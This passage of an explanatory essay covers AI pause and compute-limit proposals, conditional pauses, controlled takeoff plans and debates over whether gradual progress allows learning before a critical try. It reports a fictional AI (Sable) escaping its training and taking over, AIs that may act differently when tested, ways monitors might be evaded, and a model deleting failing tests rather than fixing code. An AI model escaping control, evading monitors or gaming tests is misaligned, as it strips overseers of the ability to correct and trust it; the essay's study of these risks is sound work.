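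In this example, the limit falls by a factor of 100 because of uncertainty about the danger level, 9 because of the delay and only about 7 because of the jump. Even someone who expected no jumps would set it at around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The smallest jump that AI Impacts recorded was equal to ten years of progress, which at the same rate would be a factor of almost 60,000. A jump of that size would lower the limit to about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of what the largest training runs use today. The danger levels are invented, but the example shows that uncertainty and slow government are enough to justify a low limit, though not an extremely low one unless a large jump is also expected.

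### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training a new model with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
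| Post-training a model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

For a monitored run, the developer would have to hand over its code and show inspectors its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, which could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could exempt safe activities that exceed the limits. In an emergency, its head could change the limits immediately for up to thirty days, which would remove some of the delay that the third premise is about.

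The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. No treaty could stop people from using the published models, but Scher and colleagues think the limit could stop anyone from improving them substantially.

The cap on clusters is meant to stop people from secretly breaking the training limits. Assume that each H100 performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second. Sixteen of them perform 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>, so the time to reach the prohibited level is:

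10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 6.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 723 days

That is about two years, while reaching the monitored level of 10<sup>22</sup> would take about a week. Both figures assume that the developer trains with less precise, faster arithmetic, at two and a half times the speed of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> used earlier for an H100. At the slower speed, the run would take about five years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that even a two-year run would be longer than any before it, and that inspectors might notice.

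Frontier developers use far more computing power. In mid-2026 the research group Epoch AI listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a later New York Times figure of nearly 10<sup>27</sup> for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is almost a thousand times the proposed limit, and would take sixteen H100s nearly 2,000 years. The largest data centre in June 2025 already had the computing power of 300,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's count. If all of it were used for one training run at the speed assumed here, it would reach the limit in under an hour.

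The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes these limits even though it says today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and it would prefer to let the world have the most advanced AI that is safe. It hopes that the dangerous level is above today's frontier, but does not know how far above. It assumed that the agreement would take one or two years to come into force, during which better algorithms would make a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP more capable. Partly to leave a margin for this, it set the limit at about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a near-frontier model in 2025.

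The reasons for the lower numbers are mostly practical. Models trained with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP have so far appeared harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to exceed that by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A stricter cap would be harder to enforce, because inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100. The team admits that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of sixteen either.

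Critics can reasonably ask why the limit should be so far below models that have not caused a catastrophe. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" only above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and even then it requires precautions such as testing and incident reporting, not a halt. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below what already exists, since it made the great naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, but those powers knew what a battleship could do. The MIRI Technical Governance Team calls its own number a gamble that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence, and says that negotiators should feel free to change it.

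The gamble gets riskier as algorithms improve. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. backslashN fears that dangerous training may soon be possible on unmonitored computers. That much compute is only a hundred times the limit in the MIRI ban. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, developers could legally match those models in a little over four years. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to catch up with existing models might be falling 60-fold a year. At that rate, developers would need less than fourteen months.

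This is why the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues note that steady progress would give plenty of warning that the limits were failing, while a breakthrough like the transformer might give hardly any. They also concede that the treaty would fail if a different approach to AI succeeded with far less compute. Byrnes expects that kind of breakthrough. If he is right, limits on chips and training runs would do little, and the treaty would depend almost entirely on its restrictions on research.

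## The argument from gradual progress to waiting for clearer signs

Someone can fear superintelligence as much as MIRI does and still think that now is the wrong time to stop AI development. If progress is gradual, dangerous behaviour should appear first in systems too weak to do much harm, as Kulveit expects of deception, and governments can wait until they see it. People who argue for waiting also give three reasons not to stop early as a precaution. First, stronger systems give researchers better evidence about safety and can do part of the research. Second, the world will tolerate only a limited delay, and a year of delay helps most when systems are just below the dangerous level. Third, stopping too soon loses benefits and uses up political support that may be needed later.

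### Why a late stop might buy more

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 debate on pausing AI that engineers almost never get a complex system right the first time. They build it, see how it fails and fix it. A pause in 2023 would have left safety researchers testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. Belrose thought the field had already been through something similar before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and so wrote mostly theory. MIRI has since admitted that its own theoretical work failed.

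This argument has weakened as AI has improved. A halt today would leave researchers with years of experiments to do on models much stronger than GPT-4. A better reason to continue is that future models may do safety research far faster than people can. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity in 2026 that human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow" and that any time gained from a slowdown should go mainly to automating their work safely.

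If Carlsmith is right, the timing of a halt matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of countries can sustain a halt for four years, and that each year of research during it cuts the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point if humans do most of the work, or by three points if AIs close to superintelligence help. Halting early would then reduce the risk by 2 points and halting late by 12. But waiting also adds a risk that developers will pass the dangerous level before anyone stops them. If waiting adds more than about 10 points of risk in this way, the early halt is better.

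In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies. He prefers a global pause lasting decades, but if governments never agree to one, he wants safety-minded companies to "burn the lead". A company six months ahead of its careless rivals would stop at the last possible moment and spend the six months on alignment, using AIs on the brink of superintelligence. He calls this plan dangerous but cannot think of a better one if the race continues.

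Delay also has costs. Carlsmith compares them with the benefits in a simple model, in which another year of delay is worthwhile roughly when:

fall in AI risk during the year > risk during the year from other causes that safe superintelligence would remove

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion. Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. A year of delay that cut AI risk by one percentage point would therefore be worthwhile both for people alive today and for humanity's long-term survival, while a cut of 0.3 points would be worthwhile only for long-term survival. Carlsmith expects the early years of a slowdown to be easily worthwhile, because researchers would start with the easiest problems. He reports that Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, found at most a few years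 of delay worthwhile, even if the initial risk was 99%. Carlsmith gives future generations much more weight and would accept a longer delay, but he objects to advocates who demand something close to proof of safety before development resumes.

### Conditional pauses

A conditional pause is meant to get the timing right by setting the rule for stopping in advance. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, made an influential case for it in October 2023. A developer specifies which abilities would be dangerous and what safeguards each would require, then tests its models at set intervals as it scales them up. If a model acquires a dangerous ability before the safeguards are ready, the developer stops until they are. When Hubinger wrote, Anthropic had just adopted a policy of this kind, which called for new tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold.

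Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and might as well ask developers to adopt that condition now. Companies would agree more readily to a promise that barely restricted them until danger appeared, and governments could later turn it into law. He thought this approach would work only if developers understood how their models work inside before any model became able to deceive its testers.

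The idea spread quickly. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. A year later Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make weapons.

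Anthropic could keep selling the model with those safeguards in place, so they cost it far less than a halt to training would have. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. Its revised policy committed the company to a delay only if it was leading the field and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said that stopping alone made little sense while competitors continued. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

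Hubinger's promise was easy to make because the danger seemed far off. It became harder to keep as the danger came closer, and a company acting alone could not be sure that keeping it would make anyone safer. Five months later Kaplan signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the request by AI company employees for government help in building the means to slow down. It gives the same reason, that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

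Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, responded with four rules that the government could impose on American companies:

- Stop improving frontier models for a time, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers.
- Reserve perhaps 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes, which leaves 5% for everything else.
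- Let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Set a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

Lifland and colleagues think the government could start with the simplest rule today and move to better ones as it learns. They consider the risk limit the best of the four in principle, since it restricts danger directly and rewards companies for choosing safer methods. But their example limit of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month adds up to about 11% over a year. A risk limit also depends on assessors' judgement, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it more easily than a rule about computing power.

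### Plan A: a controlled takeoff

The most detailed plan for a controlled takeoff is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Its six authors include Kokotajlo and Greenblatt. *AI 2040* presents its "Plan A" as a story about what governments should do, not a prediction of what they will do. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040.

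Under the deal, both countries first declare where their AI chips are. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the whole world then pauses new training runs while the two governments negotiate. Training resumes in data centres that both sides can inspect, under a capability ceiling that they raise together. Developers must publish their methods, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

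In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the ceiling on AI capability, at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that safety at this stage depends mainly on containment. The AIs work in secure data centres, where people and other AIs watch them closely, so they can do useful research even if they are not fully aligned. Vast numbers of them work on alignment for years, and people go on to superintelligence only when they are very confident in the solution. The plan depends on progress being gradual enough to include a range of capability in which AIs can solve alignment but are still too weak to escape. Kulveit thinks such in-between systems will exist, while Yudkowsky doubts that people could use them safely.

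Plan A sets a deadline because it predicts that any deal will weaken over time. Astral Codex Ten points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would still eventually reach an intelligence explosion with them, though it would need more than a decade. Training also requires fewer computers as chips and algorithms improve, until a few scattered ones might be enough.

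According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. The project is less sure of this than the report suggests. Its scenario also describes a "Plan S", a shutdown lasting decades, and when a reader argued for something close to it, the project replied that Plan S was a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

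### Overhang

A halt does not stop everything that makes AI more powerful. Suppose a treaty freezes the size of training runs for ten years but lets chipmakers carry on improving their products. Belrose noted in 2023 that computing power per dollar had been doubling about every 2.5 years. At that rate:

computing power per dollar after ten years = 2<sup>10 ÷ 2.5</sup> = 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 times the starting level

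If the treaty ends after ten years, a developer with the same budget as before can train a model with 16 times the compute in a single step. After twenty years the factor would be 256. Researchers would probably also have found better algorithms. If the halt slowed algorithmic progress from threefold a year to threefold every four years, ten years would still bring another 16-fold gain, or about 250-fold combined with the extra compute. This stored-up potential is called an overhang.

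Belrose expected AI progress to be gradual by default. She thought that almost all the risk of an AI catastrophe came from sudden takeoffs, in which people could not learn from one system before facing the next. She concluded that a pause could increase the danger by causing the jump that its supporters fear.

Governments could avoid much of the jump by lifting the limit gradually. If they let the largest permitted training run double in size each year, a 16-fold hardware overhang would take four years to use up, and they could stop again if tests went badly. They could also restrict chips and research during the halt, as MIRI's draft does, to reduce the overhang. Belrose's example assumed that governments would not restrict hardware, which she thought was politically realistic.

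She replied that a gradual release would not fully solve the problem, because developers would still gain computing power faster than they would have without a pause. She also doubted that governments would manage the release well. With countries outside the agreement catching up and the public quarrelling over when to resume, governments might well end the pause in a rush. This is a fair objection to a pause that covers only some countries, the kind Belrose had in mind. It is weaker against a global pause, but Belrose opposed that too, because she feared that a world authority strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

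An overhang also does not put AI ahead of where it would have been without the halt. Without the halt, developers would have had the same chips and algorithms and used them sooner. The halt gives people more years to prepare, but faster progress follows it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several common arguments against slowing down, including the belief that smooth progress matters more than having more time. Someone who would rather have the extra years can accept the overhang argument and still support a halt.

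Plan A deals with the problem by making progress reversible. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes arrangements to destroy the chips built since the deal if it breaks down, such as kill switches that each side holds over the other's data centres. The countries would then have less computing power to race with, although they would keep the better algorithms.

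### Global shutdown or controlled takeoff

In 2025, people who wanted a global shutdown debated people who wanted a controlled takeoff. Both groups thought the current AI race was reckless, and both plans begin with governments gathering the world's AI chips into places they can monitor. The groups disagreed about what to do with the chips next.

Supporters of a controlled takeoff wanted to run contained AIs on alignment research. The main advocate of a shutdown in the discussion agreed that this might work, but suspected that the hardest parts of alignment need precise conceptual reasoning, which AI companies are not especially good at. People can check a program by running it, whereas a subtly wrong theory of alignment may convince everyone until it fails. A company under pressure to release its next product would also find it convenient to believe that its safeguards were good enough.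 Either plan could remove that pressure if someone outside the companies controlled the chips and decided which training runs could go ahead.

The strongest objection to a shutdown was that it would not last. Leaders lose elections or die, the balance of power shifts, and hidden data centres become easier to build. If a shutdown began before AI could help much with alignment and collapsed ten years later, developers might rush through the rest of the takeoff with little more protection than before. One participant also expected ageing leaders to run secret projects in the hope that superintelligence would extend their lives. Others answered that most people care about those who will outlive them and would refuse to put the world at risk.

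Supporters of a shutdown thought their plan would be easier to agree on and enforce because "everyone stops" is a simple rule. A controlled takeoff needs officials who can tell a safe training run from an unsafe one, year after year, while companies lobby them. A shutdown also leaves more room for error, because if it fails, the world is still some distance from superintelligence, whereas a controlled takeoff would fail when superintelligence is close. This advantage shrinks as an overhang builds up, since the remaining distance then takes less time to cover.

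They also disagreed about whether a halt needs an exit plan. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make some people more intelligent, and leave alignment to them. In 2026, one *AI 2040* author doubted that anyone could raise the intelligence of the whole population within thirty years, and worried that a small group of enhanced people might just build superintelligence faster. The advocate of enhancement replied that people might be nowhere near understanding alignment, and should leave the decision to wiser successors. People who think alignment needs decades of human thought will want a halt that long, while those who expect AI to do most of the work in a few years will see little point in it. Neither belief depends much on whether AI progresses in jumps.

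The two camps were closer to agreeing on the first step. A supporter of controlled takeoff thought it would be reasonable to prepare with a short shutdown, and Plan A now begins with such a shutdown.

### Building the brakes first

Carlsmith proposes that governments build the ability to stop before they decide when to use it, which he calls "building the brakes". He wants them to develop monitoring and enforcement now, then require approval at each new level of capability. This resembles Hubinger's conditional pause, except that independent regulators rather than the developer would judge the evidence. Restrictions would continue after each approval, so nobody would have to declare the alignment problem solved.

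He thinks rival countries may find it easier to cooperate than pessimists assume. In his example, a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it races to superintelligence and wins, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the country does better to race too. If the rival is going slowly, racing would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so the country has good reason to go slowly too. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and a credible agreement could change those expectations. The argument fails if one government does not believe in the danger at all.

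Carlsmith doubts that any halt could last for decades, mainly because better algorithms are hard to detect. At recent rates of algorithmic progress, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A halt would probably slow this progress, since researchers need a lot of computing power for experiments. He therefore expects that a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, and believes these would be the most valuable years.

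Approval at each stage is also harder to arrange between countries than within one. An American regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors. If Chinese inspectors had to approve an American model, the United States would assume that the methods used to build it would soon reach Chinese developers. Plan A avoids this by publishing everything, but Carlsmith expects the security services of whichever country is ahead to resist giving up its lead. His greatest worry is that enforcement would concentrate power in one government or project. He still wants countries to be able to slow or halt AI development, but accepts that the harms of doing so might outweigh the benefits.

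### Whether anyone would act on the sign

All these plans depend on people recognising danger and responding in time, which is the weakest part of the case for waiting. In Plan A, the deal comes in 2029, only one year before AI companies would otherwise have built superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten says that several alarming events have by then convinced the American government that it is losing control, and that the equipment to verify a deal would take one or two years to prepare. A government that ordered the equipment only after those events could easily be too late, so even people who want to stop late have reason to prepare before the signs are clear.

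Better information would help, but people can learn that something is dangerous without agreeing to stop it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes the publication rules in Plan A as a way for people to learn which practices are dangerous and stop them. A critique of the plan, *AI 2040*: Is it Actually a Deal?, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see what everyone's chips are doing but contains no procedure for making decisions. American and Chinese officials could look at the same worrying test result and disagree about what it meant, and the country that expected to gain more from the next model would have a motive to call the result harmless.

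Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he expects political will to grow as AI disrupts more people's lives and evidence of danger accumulates. That is possible, but AI would become more valuable to companies and armies at the same time. Anthropic's retreat from its commitment shows that a developer can take the danger seriously, write down a stopping rule years in advance and still abandon it when competition makes it hard to keep.

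Governments could rely less on warning signs if they put the burden of proof on developers, forbidding each step until the developer had produced good evidence of safety, as regulators already do with new drugs and aircraft. Missing a warning sign would then do less harm, because the developer would still need evidence of safety to continue. How long development stopped would depend on the standard of evidence, and a strict enough standard would turn this rule, too, into an early halt.

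## Whether gradual progress gives more than one chance

People who want to wait for clearer signs hope to learn from weak AI. They would have to rely on those lessons at the first critical try, with an AI that nobody could stop if it went wrong. If gradual progress turned that one try into a series of recoverable attempts, knowing whether progress will be gradual or sudden would largely settle whether to halt AI development early or ban only superintelligence.

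Collier concludes that if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares make MIRI's case for a worldwide halt. They write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test", and people rarely solve a hard technical problem without learning from mistakes. Collier objects that they assume today's AI is so unlike superintelligence that studying it can teach us nothing.

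### Whether the book depends on a jump

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument does not need an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately left one out of their fictional AI takeover story until after the AI controls the planet. Engineers leave a new model called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. It finds a way around its training against escaping and takes over the world within months. It considers making itself far more intelligent, but holds off because it does not yet know how to align the improved version with itself.

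Collier then agreed that "FOOM" was too extreme a term for what the book relied on, but she still thought the story needed a radical break between Sable and earlier models. Overnight, Sable becomes able to deliberately change its own weights to reason better, and it starts to think in a way its makers cannot read. A commenter defended the story as fairly ordinary, arguing that earlier models in the book had already thought about avoiding retraining and that Sable's gains came from three engineering advances, much like those between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The commenter still expected real progress to be a bit smoother.

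Collier has a point about the story, in which Sable's safeguards fail after a single night of unusually fast improvement, but the book's argument need not depend on such a jump. In a discussion of Collier's review, Garrett Baker quoted the book's online supplement, which says that thresholds hardly matter to Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that superintelligence would be deadly. It is enough that AI keeps improving until it surpasses us. Thresholds do make it more urgent to act early. Our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to go the rest of the way, so anyone who waited for the halfway point would have had almost no warning.

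### Learning is not a second try

Harms compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have only just discovered. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, and all of it is relevant, but they get only one real attempt. The attempt is critical because failure would kill everyone, however familiar the technology is. An AI that tried to take over and failed might teach developers something useful, but they would still have no experience of an AI strong enough to succeed. Harms thinks that research on current systems helps and that going slowly would help more, but he doubts that this will be enough.

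Space probes often fail in this way. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of Mars Observer, an $813 million American probe that went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had decades of experience by then, but nobody could reach the probe to repair it. NASA could try again, and its next orbiter reached Mars in 1997, but people who had lost control to a superintelligence would not get another attempt. Many satellites do work first time, though, so having only one attempt does not make failure certain.

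By the end of their exchange, Collier and Harms disagreed less than they had seemed to. Collier said she would have agreed with a book arguing that there was an "unacceptably high chance" of everyone dying. She objected that Yudkowsky and Soares instead claimed certainty. Harms agreed that their book does not prove extinction is certain.

Matthew Barnett, who joined the discussion, went further than Collier and denied that there would be any critical try. He expects many AI systems to gradually take on more control over the world, with no single release that has to be perfect. He compares this to genetically engineering people. If the technology kept improving, engineered people would eventually surpass everyone else and hold most positions of power, but nobody would build "the superhuman" on a particular day. Developers could release imperfect AI, see what went wrong and fix it in the next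 version, as Microsoft did after its Bing chatbot became hostile to users in 2023.

Barnett describes a transition with no single decisive moment, but it could still be dangerous. Another commenter replied that people could pass the point of no return long before any AI openly seized power, because companies and governments might hand over control step by step under competitive pressure. No single step would clearly be the one to refuse. Fixing each version also works only while people can still withdraw it.

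### The dragon

In the August 2025 discussion of MIRI's essay *The Problem*, Yudkowsky answered the gradualists with an analogy. Suppose a city is raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. The keepers can learn a lot from the baby dragon, but when it grows up they will have to rely on those lessons in a situation they have never faced. He argued that this is true whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade. Having a hundred dragons with different owners doesn't help either, because someone still has to find out whether the plan for controlling a hundred adult dragons works.

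In *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a critic complained that this story was the only explanation so far of why lessons from weaker AI would not carry over, and that it assumed what it needed to prove. An invented dialogue in *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* raises a similar objection. One character argues that the first critical try is just as deadly whether the transition takes a day or a decade. The other accepts that the risk is real but asks why it should be high, given that deep learning works only because models generalise well beyond their training data.

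Shlegeris, to whom Yudkowsky had addressed the story, made the objection more precise. Every test differs from reality in some way, and often the difference is harmless: a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that a safety method will fail, one has to say which difference will break it. Shlegeris thinks the worrying one is that an AI may be working against its developers, in which case it will misbehave only when it expects to succeed. So he separates the level at which AIs start plotting against people from the level at which they could win:

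- If AIs start plotting long before they could win, developers can catch clumsy attempts, try out remedies and see which ones work.
- If AIs could win long before they start plotting, developers will have very capable AIs that are not yet hostile and can help with alignment.
- If AIs reach both levels at about the same time, developers get neither advantage.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is most convincing in the last case. Shlegeris sees no strong reason to expect it if progress is gradual, though he admits that his arguments are not very robust.

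One participant thought that even the first case was less reassuring than it looked, because an AI might be able to tell whether it had a real chance to take over. Testing it would then be like testing a satellite that runs one program on the ground and a different one in space. Developers could stage fake opportunities, but the participant doubted that these would fool a superintelligence. Shlegeris replied that developers could start by fooling weaker AIs and improve their methods by practicing on them.

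Yudkowsky then described how he expects the methods to fail. In his example, two dozen things change between the AIs that people can safely test and those that could kill everyone. Careful researchers notice early signs of twelve of these changes and think of six more themselves. The other six take them by surprise, a third of their safety methods stop working, and everyone dies.

A commenter objected that losing a third of the methods need not be fatal if they back one another up. The difference can be enormous. Suppose there are six methods, each with a two-thirds chance of still working, and they fail independently:

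chance that all six work = (2/3)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 9%

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1/3)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 99.9%

The researchers will probably fail if safety requires every method to work, but they will almost certainly succeed if any one of six monitors can raise the alarm in time. However, a hostile superintelligence would look for a way past all six at once, so the monitors' failures might not be independent.

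Shlegeris also said he would change his mind, and expect more surprises at the next step, if researchers kept finding strange new behaviour with every tenfold increase in effective compute and could not find it in weaker models even when they went back to look. Yudkowsky pointed out that Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was already deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code. Shlegeris thought this was a poor example, because many people had predicted such cheating years earlier. Yudkowsky replied that what people could have discovered in time doesn't matter if in practice they don't discover it.

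### Three years with near-human AI

In the same discussion, a defender of MIRI's essay asked whether the conclusion would change if people had three years to work with near-human AI before it became obviously superintelligent. A critic answered that this would make an AI takeover seem about a third as likely.

That would cut a 90% risk to 30%, which is a large change in the forecast. It might not change the policy, though, because Scher and colleagues already call a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable. One of the essay's editors thought the speed of takeoff made no difference to what people should do, and was about 70% confident that most of the essay's points also held for a slow takeoff. Shlegeris, who put the chance of AI takeover at about 35%, replied that MIRI should still mention the window. Many readers reject MIRI's conclusion because they think those years might be enough.

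A third participant was more hopeful about the window, giving a 60% chance that AIs would not plot against people until some time after they had overtaken top experts at nearly everything. This person put the chance that this would happen and that people would also have time to hand over alignment research successfully at about 35%. The essay's editor found all such stories far-fetched and suspected that if one failed, the others would too.

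The window is useful only if enough safety research gets done in it. *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025) defended the book, and Greenblatt argued in the comments that it underrates how much AI could help. He imagined a million AIs, each somewhat smarter than a person, working on alignment for the equivalent of 100 years. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it very unlikely that people could get that much work out of AIs unless they first paused or substantially slowed development. Greenblatt disagreed with "very unlikely", but then used a figure fifty times smaller, about 100,000 AIs for 20 years each. After thinking about whether alignment could keep up, he expected to raise his estimate of the risk.

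Besides disputing the numbers, Soares doubted that a large amount of weaker AI labour could add up to a solution, or that people would recognise the right approach if an AI proposed it. If he is right, more years with near-human AI would produce more research but not much more safety. On Greenblatt's view, those years are very valuable, and governments have a strong reason to prolong them, as a controlled takeoff would.

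### MacAskill's criticism

The philosopher Will MacAskill also thought the book left out the most important period, complaining in his review that it moves from today's models straight to AI far beyond human ability. He expects people to align an AI slightly below human level, then use its help to align a slightly better one, and so on up to superintelligence. He still expects progress to speed up. His best guess is that once AI can do all AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years do now, and he gives a 10–20% chance to a much larger acceleration.

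Whether such a chain is safe depends on how the risk changes as the steps get smaller. If every step carries the same chance of a fatal mistake:

chance of getting through safely = (1 − risk per step)<sup>number of steps</sup>

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI development takes ten steps with a 5% risk at each. The chance of getting through them all is about 60%. With twenty steps, each half as risky, it is still about 60%, so dividing the same leap into smaller steps doesn't help by itself, much as Yudkowsky's dragon story would suggest. But if people learn enough between the twenty steps to cut the risk of each to 1%, the chance rises to about 82%. Gradual progress therefore helps when lessons from one system reduce the risk of the next by more than the smaller step size alone would.

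Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that slower progress would help about as much as giving an alchemist ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. He also doubted that progress would stay smooth all the way to superintelligence, because technology trends often hold for a few years and then change. He thought nobody could be more than about 90% confident in all the assumptions behind MacAskill's optimism, which would leave at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster, a risk few people would accept when putting their family on a plane.

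Bensinger read MacAskill as telling governments to stand back and let companies race, which MacAskill denied. He puts the risk of AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and wants governments to try many things at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He opposes an immediate global halt because he thinks it extremely unlikely to happen and fears that a badly designed one would let laggards catch up. He leans towards thinking that faster progress now would be mildly good, because an intelligence explosion that began sooner would have less computing power behind it, so it would be slower and give society more time to react.

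Harms and others say that current safety work is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill also asked MIRI how anyone could be so sure that it would remain insufficient after AIs had joined in and people had gained extra time. Bensinger's analogy to alchemy does not answer his question. Alchemists failed because chemistry cannot change one element into another, but nobody has shown that alignment is impossible in that way, and Harms thinks it can be done in principle.

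### Who combines which forecast with which policy

If the forecast decided the policy, people who expect gradual progress would mostly agree on what to do. They do not:

| Who | Forecast | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A sudden takeoff is likely, but the danger does not depend on it | Early halt |
| Alexander | Doubts that an AI will become dangerous too fast for anyone to notice | Global pause lasting decades |
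| Greenblatt | AIs slightly better than people come before far stronger ones | Controlled takeoff, as a co-author of Plan A |
| Shlegeris | Several years of near-human AI are plausible | Gradual safety measures, with the option to slow down later |
| MacAskill | Fast progress without large jumps | Many measures at once, but no immediate halt |
| Collier | Continuous progress | Continued safety research, without MIRI's chip controls |
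| Barnett | Control passes gradually to many AI systems | Release AI, then correct its faults |

Alexander rejects the forecast of sudden progress. He has argued with Yudkowsky and Soares about why they imagine a single AI going "from zero to scary" before anyone notices, and says he does not really understand their reasons. Yet he would prefer a longer pause than many people who fear superintelligence. Barnett also expects gradual change but draws almost the opposite conclusion.

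Expecting a sudden takeoff does not settle the policy question either. MIRI expected one for years while it worked mainly on alignment theory. Astral Codex Ten explains that this made sense if one team's AI would pull far ahead of everyone else's. That team could do everything right without persuading any government, so the priority was to solve the technical problems in advance. A slower takeoff makes it more useful to be able to influence governments and companies, so by this reasoning gradual progress is a reason to put more effort into policy.

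The people in the table differ more consistently over whether safety methods that work on weaker AI will also work on stronger AI. Barnett expects developers to keep correcting faults as they appear. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think the methods could carry over if developers were careful, but doubt that developers will be. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the methods to fail. If they are right, a slow takeoff would only postpone the disaster. Even a sudden takeoff might be safe, however, if the methods carried over reliably and developers had good ones before it began.

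Suddenness still matters, because a larger gap between one system and the next makes methods less likely to carry over and leaves less time to repair them. How much risk people will accept matters too. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, thinks it is unreasonable to be 98% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. But he thinks an estimate above 20% is easy to defend, and that a risk that high would justify many of the book's conclusions.

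Yudkowsky allowed that a different view of alignment might call for a different policy. He wrote that if researchers really could produce a great solution after a couple more years of testing, which he does not believe, the world might be able to gain that time with measures less drastic than a worldwide shutdown.

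## What capability measurements since 2020 show

In 2020 the best language model could not reliably add two four-digit numbers. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Several groups measured the progress in between, and most of their curves are smooth and steep, and have become steeper since 2024. None shows a jump close to the ten years' worth of progress that AI Impacts looked for in older technologies. But the newest measurements are too imprecise to rule out a jump of about a year, which halved the warning time in the earlier table.

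### Scaling laws and GPT-3

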